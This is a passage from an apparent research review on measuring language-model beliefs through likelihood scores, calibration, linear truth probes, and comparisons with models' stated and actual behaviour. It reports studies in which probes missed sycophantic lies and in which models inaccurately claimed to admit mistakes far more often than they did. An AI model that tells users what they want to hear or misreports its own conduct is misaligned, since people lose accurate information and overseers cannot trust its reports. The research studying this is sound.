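The first uses the raw probabilities from one wording. It is either the top answer's share or the gap between that share and the runner-up's.

The second measures consistency across five wordings of each fact. The simplest version counts how many of the five give the same answer. A better one adds up that answer's shares in the wordings that give it and divides by five. If three wordings give Afghanistan with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the confidence is 2.4 / 5 = 0.48. When the wordings give different answers, the researchers take either the most common answer or the one from the wording whose top answer has the lowest share.

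The third adds an expression of certainty to the sentence, as in "Balach Marri possibly died in Afghanistan", "certainly died" or "I'm 75% confident that", and then checks whether the top answer's share changes as it should.

They compared ten causal models, which read from left to right, with six masked models, which predict hidden words from both sides. The causal models were versions of GPT-2, OPT and Gemma, and the masked ones were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. The largest had 7 billion parameters. The table gives the calibration error for seven of the models in percentage points, computed with 20 groups of equal size.

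| Model | Accuracy | Top share | Gap | Average, most common answer | Average, least confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62.4% | 7.7 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 50.0% | 11.3 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 42.8% | 15.4 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 25.3% | 24.0 | 12.8 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 | 12.8% | 29.5 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| RoBERTa large | 21.1% | 44.1 | 29.1 | 22.8 | 14.4 |
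| XLM-RoBERTa base | 11.2% | 58.5 | 42.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 |

The top share was too high on every model when taken at face value. Averaging over wordings helped most, which supports using several frames for a belief score. But the best column comes from taking the answer the model was least confident in, which is a sensible way to counter overconfidence but a strange way to find out what a model believes. Counting agreements did badly. GPT-2's Brier score on that measure was 0.315 with the most common answer, worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% every time. So a model can give the same wrong answer in several wordings.

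The gap also worked well, but it can't be used in the same way with only two anchors. If they have equal shares, the gap is zero, which would mean the answer had no chance of being right, though a guess between two answers is right half the time.

Calibration improved with accuracy, but Kissling and colleagues worry that this could be misleading. If a model's confidence is always very high, its calibration error will shrink as its accuracy rises, even if its confidence gets no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. They therefore compared five pairs of causal and masked models with similar accuracy, and the causal models were clearly better calibrated. GPT-2 large and RoBERTa large were both right about 21% of the time, but their Brier scores for the gap were 0.163 and 0.278. The researchers suspect that the scoring method caused the difference, because masked models don't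 directly assign a probability to a whole sentence.

Two of their checks give reason to doubt that belief scores are calibrated. With causal models, the calibration error was larger when there were fewer options, and a belief score has only two. Averaging the log-likelihood per token reduced the calibration error, but it also reduced accuracy and kept one OPT model from ever assigning any answer a probability above 50%. The length correction in a belief score has a similar effect.

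Adding expressions of certainty mostly made calibration worse. "Certainly" increased the calibration error of every model. "Possibly" should make the options more equal, since someone can consistently be said to have possibly died in Afghanistan and possibly in Iran, but it reduced the error only for the three largest models and the smaller version of RoBERTa, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. For Gemma 7B, "I'm 0% confident" and "I'm 100% confident" both increased the error. The models tested are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Kissling and colleagues don't expect their error figures to carry over to questions without a fixed list of answers.

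### Whether a score is a degree of belief

Kadavath and colleagues wrote that if a model's true-or-false answers are better than chance, and especially if they are calibrated, P(True) indicates whether the model believes an answer. They are making a further inference, from how often answers are right to what the model thinks.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences, or degrees of belief, to models generally mean it literally, because they want models to report their own uncertainty honestly. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. For example, probes can detect from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but this could also happen if the model had desires that correlated with the truth.

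Even if models have credences, output probabilities may not measure them. The probabilities apply to tokens and credences apply to claims, so a researcher needs a principle that connects the two. Keeling and Street try three such principles, using the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?"

The simple principle equates the model's credence with the probability it assigns to "Yes". It fails because "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim. The additive principle adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative words. It fails because some probability always goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle", so the probabilities for yes and no don't add up to 1. The normalised principle divides the affirmative total by the total for all affirmations and denials, much as a belief score does. But this leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the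 claim. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, it isn't clear how to combine them into a single credence. Even if a principle solved this, we would still have to choose between different wordings of the question.

These arguments show that a belief score isn't identical to a credence, but the score could still carry information about one. You can use a thermometer that reads two degrees too high to find out which of two rooms is warmer. Keeling and Street allow that combining the answers to many wordings might help, but they want an independent reason to think the result would track the model's credence.

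Calibration doesn't show that a score reflects what a model believes. Keeling and Street quote earlier researchers who pointed out that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". A newsreader who reads out the weather forecast gives well-calibrated chances of rain without having any opinion about the weather. Beliefs can also be miscalibrated, as when someone is completely sure of something false. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) say that models too may hold miscalibrated beliefs "in good faith".

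Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary temperature is the one used in training, usually 1, but Kadavath and colleagues needed 2.5 to make their post-trained model's scores match how often its answers were right. An answer that gets 99% at a temperature of 1 might get 86% at 2.5, and the better match at 2.5 doesn't show that the model is 86% sure.

### How a correction can hide a false belief

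The six margins, from 2 to 7, could also come from a model that has no bias towards YES and believes all six statements, but believes the three myths less firmly than the three truths. A cut-off at 4.5 would still give 100% accuracy, but a researcher who reported the corrected scores as beliefs would wrongly say that the model rejected the myths.

Negated statements might distinguish these two cases, which truth labels can't do. If the myth's margin of 3 comes from a YES bias of 4.5 and a belief of −1.5, its negation should have a margin of 4.5 + 1.5 = 6, and the model will output YES for both. If the model instead believes the myth, the negation should have a margin of −3, and the model will output NO for it. This check doesn't use truth labels, so it can't hide a false belief the way they can.

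It assumes that the bias is the same for a statement and its negation, which may be wrong. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions, such as whether a label applied and whether it didn't. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both statements in 196 pairs. It gave too little probability to the claim that a label didn't apply, even when the question avoided the word "not" by naming the other two labels. Jev, which its developer trained for calibrated decisions, was off by only 0.064, but that is still about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce.

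*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an ideal that such scores fall short of, in which all of a model's credences come from a single probability distribution over the ways the world could be. How far a model falls short also depends on the prompt. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone with incoherent probabilities. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that changing the prompt could make a model's forecasts of the same events more or less coherent, and that averaging repeated answers improved coherence only modestly.

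Yamin and colleagues propose testing a probability against decisions instead. If a model's reported probability that a patient has a disease captures everything it believes about whether the patient has it, its choice of treatment shouldn't provide any further clue. As the reported probability rises, the model's choices should also shift towards treatments that make more sense if the disease is present. They found that models' decisions did contain extra information, but only a little for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder similarly found that, in the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from many responses. Both results are about probabilities that models state in words, but a researcher could run the same tests on a belief score, since the tests need only a number for each case and the model's decisions.

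## How likelihood scores compare with linear probes

All the scores so far come from a model's output probabilities. A linear probe uses the activations that produce those probabilities, so it might find knowledge that never reaches the output. Two recent studies differ on how much of this knowledge there is.

### Training and testing a truth probe

Researchers usually train and test a truth probe in four steps.

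1. Collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false).
2. Run each statement through the model and save the activations at one layer, which is one stage of the model's computation. Researchers usually take them at the last token, because a model that reads from left to right has only seen the whole statement by then.
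3. Fit the probe. The activations are a list of numbers, h, often several thousand long. The probe learns a weight for each number, w, and a constant, b, that bring p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.
4. Test the probe on new statements, preferably about topics that the training data didn't cover.

A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, often called a truth direction. The averaging method that Li and Kim used for grammar gives another truth direction, from the average activations of false statements to the average activations of true ones.

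A probe's accuracy depends heavily on the test statements. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated an earlier experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30B, using small neural networks as probes. The probes were tested on each topic after being trained only on the others. At the model's last layer, they correctly classified 97% of statements about capitals but only 72% of those about animals. The statements about capitals were easy partly because the probes' training data included many similar statements about cities.

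### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. You could forecast prices perfectly by reversing his tips, but your forecasts wouldn't be his beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own forecasts. Likewise, a probe is trained to make predictions from whatever information it can extract from a model's activations, so its predictions may not be the model's beliefs. They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding. A pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses that information, and the pattern could misrepresent the truth. A probe's high AUC is evidence only for the first condition.

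Researchers can test whether a model uses a probe's direction by changing the activations along it and checking whether the output changes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did this in *Pretty Linear Liars* with people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They fitted one probe by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared errors and puts no limit on the weights. They then replaced the component of one person's activations along the probe's direction with the value from another person. If the model uses that direction, its completion of "was born in 19" should move towards the other person's decade.

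The probe had the smallest errors on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction left the mean squared error between the predicted decade and the other person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the data less closely, but swapping along its direction cut the error to 7.1. Swapping along a direction chosen for its effect on the output cut it to 6.4.

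A formula explains the failure. Along each of the main directions in which the activations vary, the probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the activations + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, λ is zero. If the activations hardly vary in some direction, the denominator is tiny, and even a trace of accidental covariance produces an enormous weight. The probe then relies on directions that make almost no difference to the model.

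The experiment shows that a probe can decode information well by reading something the model hardly uses, although it tested birth years rather than truth, and many truth probes do include a penalty. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes available information from information that is causally used, and describes a model's activations as rich and redundant compared with its output. It is still unclear how much of the information about truth a likelihood score would miss.

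### Right answers that a model never gives

The best-known evidence that likelihoods miss a lot is the *Inside-Out* study by Gekhman and colleagues. They define knowledge relative to a scoring method. For one question,

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

According to that method, a model knows a fact perfectly if K is 1. It has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities, by a statistically significant amount.

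The Volvo B58 question shows how this works. Gemma 2 9B had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs.

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 3 of 8 | BMW |
| Per-token probability | 2 of 8 | BMW |
| P(True) | 5 of 8 | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied |
| Linear probe | 8 of 8 | Volvo Buses |

The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would have rejected all six answers, so a probe can rank answers perfectly even when its cut-off is in the wrong place.

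The full study used about 1,700 questions on four subjects: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues tested post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, they generated one answer by having the model pick the most probable token at every step, then sampled 1,000 more. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. If the right answer from their database wasn't among the samples, they added it.

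The researchers trained the probe on up to 2,000 other questions per model that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they used the right answer and a wrong one sampled from the same model. Including questions the model couldn't answer could have taught the probe to detect whether the model knew the answer, instead of which answer was right. Using invented wrong answers could have taught it to detect improbable text.

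The probe had a higher average K than any of the three likelihood scores for every model and subject. On average, it beat the best of them by 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best likelihood score, which suggests that the models were better at checking an answer than at producing it.

For 56% of the questions, every answer the model generated was wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never generated the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one when it was added. The figure fell to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

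A right answer is more likely to rank first by chance when there are fewer wrong answers. The Volvo question had four wrong answers, so a random ranking would put "Volvo Buses" first one time in five. With a hundred wrong answers, this would happen about 1% of the time. Chance can't explain the probe's consistent advantage in K, but it may account for some of the 9%.

Another possible explanation is that the probe learned partly to recognise how the database writes names. The right answers used in training all matched the database's wording exactly, and so did the answers that the researchers added. A classifier given only the text of the answers would show how much this matters.

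The practical gain was small. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answers missing from the samples had been added to the candidates.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found similar knowledge without a probe. They gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token made the models less accurate.

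The first token also reveals part of the answer, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the model already knew it. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that began the same type of answer and had been equally probable. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. So the output probabilities contained some of the missing knowledge, but only after the model had the first token.

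### A model that answers YES to everything

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what looks like hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave models a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, allowing only YES or NO as an answer. They used 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones, and made each invalid conclusion by changing the meaning of a valid one with a single edit. The proofs had 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested a probe on a structure that wasn't in its training data.

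The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES all 1,200 times, but its margin between YES and NO still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. A probe reached an AUC of 0.964.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the more probable of YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
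| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Fitting a single cut-off raised the small model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin did equally well and needed no labels, but it did require knowing that half the conclusions were valid. Contextual calibration reached only 55.9%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81%, mostly by recentering the margins, whose order changed little.

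The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of the 8B model's answers contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing the probabilities of YES and NO avoids this problem.

At 8B, the margin had an AUC of 0.980, meaning that it ranked 2% of the pairs wrongly. The probe's AUC was 0.008 higher, so it removed about 40% of those errors. On the 82 items that the 4B model got wrong, the probe was right 63.4% of the time. Probes can therefore be useful for finding a capable model's mistakes, even if they add little to its average score.

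The small model's YES answers also did not come from training it to please people. The base model, which had no such training, already answered YES almost every time.

### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to tell apart three possible reasons why a model's answers don't distinguish true from false at all.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
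| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new cut-off |
| Concealed | Ranks at chance | Ranks well | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Ranks poorly | Ranks no better | Nothing that reads these activations |

Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated on the logic items, with a small "concealed" part, meaning information that the probe found but the output probabilities don't reflect. The term doesn't imply any intention to hide the information.

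To find out how general the problem was, the researchers tested five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer words and both orders of the options, making 120 configurations. In the 90 configurations whose answer words had a relevant meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the threshold offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond an offset of about two standard deviations, the models did no better than guessing, however well their margins ranked the items. The ranking changed much less between prompts.

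The other 30 configurations used arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With these labels, the larger models' margins sometimes reversed. With one order of the options, the 4B model's AUC was 0.03, so it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one. Changing the cut-off can't correct a reversed ranking. The output still distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones, but the model had matched them to the wrong letters.

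A weakness of the logic items is that an invalid conclusion may simply sound odd. A probe given only the conclusions, without the premises, still reached an AUC of 0.817. Villuri and colleagues therefore built a second test, in which an ant follows directions on a grid and the model has to judge a statement about where it ends up. Every false position was the true endpoint of another ant's path, so the statement alone did not reveal whether it was true, and a probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500.

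On paths of four to six steps, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which the researchers classify as absent. On paths of two or three steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This advantage of 0.118 for the probe was larger than any in the logic test. Probes may therefore improve most on likelihood scores when a model has partly worked something out.

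### Why the two studies differ

A misplaced cut-off can't explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. K depends only on how a score ranks the answers to one question, and adding the same number to every answer's score doesn't change the ranking. The fair comparison is with the probe's lead over the margin in AUC, which was about 9% of the margin's AUC at 0.6B and less than 1% at 8B. The measures aren't identical, since Villuri and colleagues ranked items from all their questions together, but the difference between the two results is still large.

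The difference between the tasks explains some of this. A logic item contains everything the model needs, and the answer is one word. A model asked to name the maker of the Volvo B58 has to retrieve an obscure name that competes with more famous ones and may be several tokens long. P(True) removes that competition because the model only has to check a proposed answer. But Gemma's 57% gap was between the probe and P(True), so replacing recall with checking didn't close it.

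The likelihood scores may also have been too weak. Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires the probe to beat every possible score based on output probabilities, but they report results for only three. Their version of P(True) used the letters "A" and "B", and in the logic test, arbitrary letters reversed some models' margins. The letters can't have reversed the margins in *Inside-Out* as a whole, because P(True) beat the other likelihood scores, but they may have weakened it.

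The probe also had the advantage of being trained on thousands of labelled answers on the same four subjects as the test, while the likelihood scores used no labels. A better comparison would fit a classifier to several likelihood scores using the same labelled answers.

Villuri and colleagues raise a further objection to studies in which models write their own answers. When they had models write the conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models' mistakes were often easy to spot because they were fragments or half-finished conclusions. The objection has less force against *Inside-Out*, where the answers are short names and are less likely to have this problem. Marking answers by keywords also made the probes look better than they were, whereas Gekhman and colleagues used a more careful judge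 for *Inside-Out* and checked its verdicts by hand.

Both results can be right. Belief scores about whether something is real resemble the logic test, because the frame states the claim and the model chooses between two answers. A researcher who uses these scores should try a new cut-off and several pairs of answer words before concluding that the model has knowledge its likelihoods don't show. A frame that the model must complete with a rare name is closer to *Inside-Out*, so a low probability for the right name is poor evidence that the model hasn't learned it.

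### Do truth probes find truth?

When a probe and a likelihood score disagree, the probe may be wrong. A probe trained on settled facts may have learned a property that only coincides with truth, such as being written in the style of Wikipedia. Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that better training data can rule out some but not all such properties.

They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation, so that the two scores add up to 1 and aren't both 0.5. On simple facts, the probes met these conditions almost perfectly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. They had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, their scores averaged 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for negated ones.

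Later results on negation are more encouraging. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the AUC on negated sentences was close to 0, so the probes ranked false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers worked well on both affirmative and negated sentences.

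An earlier study by Bürger and colleagues explained such failures by two directions in the model's activations. One separates true from false in any sentence, and along the other, true and false swap sides when the sentence contains a negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the second direction dominates in early layers and fades later. It therefore can't fully explain the failures in *Still No Lie Detector*, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. Their older model or more complicated probes may also have contributed.

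Probes can also do poorly on longer versions of the problems they were trained on. A probe trained on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", did little better than chance (an AUC of 0.57) on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different direction. Probes trained on two-step sums also worked poorly on three-step sums.

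When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction in many layers was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tested both probes and P(True), concluded that a model's representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. Researchers who switch from likelihoods to probes therefore still need to try several wordings.

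*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports the most worrying result for lie detection. Probes trained on one kind of truth in Llama-3.3-70B worked well on several others, but they missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Training on all the kinds together worked well on all of them, so the model did contain a direction that worked for sycophancy too. But researchers can only train on the kinds of lie they have examples of.

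A probe may also be detecting which answer the model would give instead of which answer is true. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second probe was more accurate, often above 90%. Researchers should therefore test truth probes on questions the model gets wrong, where the right option differs from the model's choice.

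*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge. If so, a probe might score a firmly memorised myth about goldfish as highly as a fact.

### A model's own activations and another model's

Even if a probe on one model's activations predicts that model's mistakes, a probe on another model's activations might predict them equally well. In that case, the first probe would be detecting that a question is hard, rather than anything particular to the model answering it.

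In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly. The probes used activations for the question alone, before any answer, taken either from the model being predicted or from another model. On the full sets of factual questions, probes on a model's own activations had no clear advantage for two of the three models. On mathematics questions, they had no clear advantage for any of the three.

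The researchers suspected that they had missed a difference because the models agreed so often. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed also predicted success for the other. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, each of the three models' own activations predicted its success on factual questions better than another model's activations did, but there was still no such advantage in mathematics. A further check included a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which showed the same advantage on two of the three sets of factual questions.

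The advantage was real but very small. When two models disagreed on TriviaQA, one of those sets, even a model's own activations were barely better than guessing at predicting whether it would be right. The reported differences imply an AUC of only about 0.49 to 0.57, averaged over layers.

This experiment was about whether a model will answer correctly, so it doesn't directly test probes that classify particular statements. But it suggests an easy way to check them, which is to compare their results with those of a probe on another model's activations. If the results match, they are only weak evidence that the first model has information that others lack.

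### Context and causal use

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, compared probes with a likelihood score very close to a belief score. They gave models a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a claim, such as "The children are wet", and the words "is correct" or "is incorrect". The score was the share of probability for "correct". The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, using each probe's most accurate layer.

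| Score | Accuracy, science questions | Accuracy, picture descriptions | Effect of a scrambled premise, science | Effect of a scrambled premise, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of "correct" | 80% | 69% | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| Probe trained without premises | 93% | 84% | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Probe trained with premises | 96% | 94% | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The last two columns compare the effect of random characters with that of the real premise. A value of 1 means that random characters changed the score as much as the real premise did. Values were close to 1 for both the likelihood score and the probes trained without premises. Training the probes with premises halved this value.

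The probes were clearly more accurate here. A misplaced cut-off probably doesn't explain the difference, since the likelihood score averaged about 50% on claims without a premise. However, the probes were trained on labelled data, and the model dates from 2023.

Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these truth directions. In Llama 2 13B, they moved the activations for a premise towards "false" and measured the probe's estimate of the probability that the following claim was true. The estimate fell by up to about ten percentage points for claims that the premise supported and rose for claims that it contradicted. The model apparently uses the direction to infer what follows from a premise.

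But they measured the effect with a probe along the same direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's answers would change. They report that Marks and Tegmark had earlier made a model more likely to call a false statement true by moving its activations along a truth direction. The same intervention on "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or imaginary? It is" would show whether a belief score depends on what the model represents as true. If the score stayed the same, it would need another explanation, such as the words that usually appear near the name.

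## How likelihood scores compare with what models say and do

Researchers can also check a likelihood score without looking inside the model. They can ask the model directly, or give it a task in which the belief would make a difference, and see whether the results agree with the score. Early comparisons found the score more accurate than asking, but most later comparisons on large models suggest that asking is more accurate.

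### Scoring against asking

A researcher can test whether a model has learned that "keys" takes a plural verb by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. The researcher can also quote the phrase, ask the model which word is most likely to follow it, and compare the probabilities of the same two words as its answer. If the model understood the question and could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give identical probabilities.

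*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the probabilities that models assign to text with the answers they give when prompted. It tested six models, from a very small version of Google's Flan-T5 to GPT-3.5, on four tasks: predicting a word, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging whether a sentence was good English, and choosing the better of two sentences. Direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The less a prompt resembled plain word prediction, the less the answers correlated with the direct probabilities.

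Hu and Levy suggested that the gap between a model's likelihood scores and its answers might be like the distinction linguists draw between competence, which is what a speaker knows, and performance, which is what the speaker manages to say under particular conditions. On this reading, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued instead that a model's mistakes directly reflect its competence, because extra time can't help the model correct them. His argument looks weaker now, since current models often correct their mistakes when they reason before answering.

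Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues (2024) tested the base and post-trained versions of three 7-billion-parameter models in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, the published version of their work on the nanny and the boy. Log-likelihoods worked well in all of them. When asked questions, Falcon and MPT answered every type at chance, but Mistral did not. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on pairs with swapped roles, where people score 95%.

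| Method | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the log-likelihoods of the two sentences | 82% | 73% |
| Ask which sentence is more plausible | 63% | 84% |
| Ask for a rating of each sentence from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% |
| Ask whether each sentence is plausible (guessing gives 25%) | 14% | 46% |

Post-training made Mistral's likelihoods less accurate but its answers more accurate. The best result in the table came from asking the model directly, though only one of the questions worked that well. Both versions scored 50% on another prompt, which began by defining plausibility.

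### Do a model's answers report its own probabilities?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The direct score for a pair was the difference between the log-likelihoods of its sentences. For the prompted score, they wrote eight questions, such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" The score was the difference between the log-probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences.

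At least for grammar, the older finding that likelihoods are more accurate than asking the model holds only for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. Models with 70 billion or more were more accurate when asked.

The two methods also differed in which pairs they got right. Song and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found a value of about 0.25. For example, if both methods picked the grammatical sentence in 85% of pairs and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise that to only about 81%.

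They then tested whether a model's answers are reports about its own probabilities. If so, the answers should match that model's probabilities better than another model's. A fair test needs a second model that is almost identical to the first, because any model resembles itself more than it resembles a very different one. They therefore included versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They also left out the easy pairs on which nearly every model agreed.

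A model's answers matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model about as well as they matched its own. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result, including for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer. A large model can identify which of two sentences is grammatical, but apparently not by using the probabilities it would assign to them.

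Song and colleagues treat sentence probabilities as the true measure of what a model knows about grammar, and conclude that its answers to questions about grammar reflect something else. That conclusion is hard to defend for the largest models, whose answers were right more often than their probabilities. If a model reliably identifies the grammatical sentence when asked, that ability seems to be part of what it knows.

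Both methods in these experiments read probabilities, but one scores the sentence itself and the other scores the answer to a question about it. A belief score from the frame "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" belongs with the second method, because it measures the answer to a question. The early results in favour of likelihoods are therefore no reason to prefer such a frame to a generated answer, though they are a reason for caution about using it on a small model that may not understand the question. Nutter and colleagues' belief scores and sampled answers were both answers to the same questions, which helps to explain why they agreed so closely for invented things.

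### Scoring against acting

If a score measures a belief, it should help predict what the model does. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) test this in *AgentHabit*. The test is demanding because the beliefs are about the model's own habits. They recorded how 18 models handled 86 everyday tasks, and a separate model labelled the behaviour on 23 axes. One axis is when the model asks the user questions (before its first full answer, after it, both or never). A model's habit on an axis is the label its behaviour received most often.

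Recording and labelling thousands of tasks is expensive, so the researchers tried two cheaper methods. In the first, they used a questionnaire to ask 14 of the models which description best fitted their usual behaviour. They asked each question ten times, with the options in different orders. The most frequent choice matched the model's actual habit on 50.9% of axes.

The second method used likelihoods. The researchers gave four open models (GPT-OSS 120B and three sizes of Gemma 4) a question with no answer options, for example how the assistant responds when the user's requirements can't all be met. They then scored a written definition of each label as the continuation, using the mean log-likelihood per token, and counted the highest-scoring definition as the model's choice.

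This choice matched the model's most common behaviour in 28.3% of cases, or 26 of the 92 combinations of model and axis. Each axis has three to five labels, so picking one at random would match about 25% of the time, or about 23 combinations. A difference of three could easily be luck. The paper gives a higher figure for chance, 33.3%, but that applies to the questionnaire, where ten random answers can produce a tie and a tie can count as a match. The same four models' questionnaire answers matched their most common behaviour 45.7% of the time.

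The researchers also compared the full spread of labels on each axis instead of only the most common one. This comparison doesn't favour either method, because both matched actual behaviour less closely than random answers to the questionnaire would have. The similarity was 0.492 for the likelihoods and 0.434 for the questionnaire, while random answers would have averaged 0.581 over all 14 models.

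The scoring method is probably a large part of the problem. Scoring by total log-likelihood gave the same label as scoring by the mean on only 30.4% of axes, little more often than random picks would agree. The definitions were full sentences of different lengths, and a model answering one of these questions would hardly ever use those exact words. The result is a good reason not to score long descriptions this way, but it is much weaker evidence against scoring short anchors that already appear in the question.

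The models' descriptions of themselves also often failed to match their behavior. In 96.4% of their questionnaire answers, the 14 models said they openly admit mistakes when a user points out a problem, but they did so in only 22.9% of applicable cases. In 91.4% of answers, they said they ask the user questions both before and after their first full answer, but they did so only 15.9% of the time. The likelihoods correctly identified this questioning habit for all four models with likelihood scores, while the questionnaire answers were wrong for all four.

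The models' questionnaire answers also matched other models' habits almost as often as their own (48.7% against 50.9%). The models may contain little information about their own behavior, in which case no method of reading their beliefs could reveal how they behave.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested beliefs about the world instead. Their cases came from three domains, and each had an unknown with two possible values:

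- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given data from a US health survey
- whether a particular player is the werewolf in a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to find the killer among them
- which of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result

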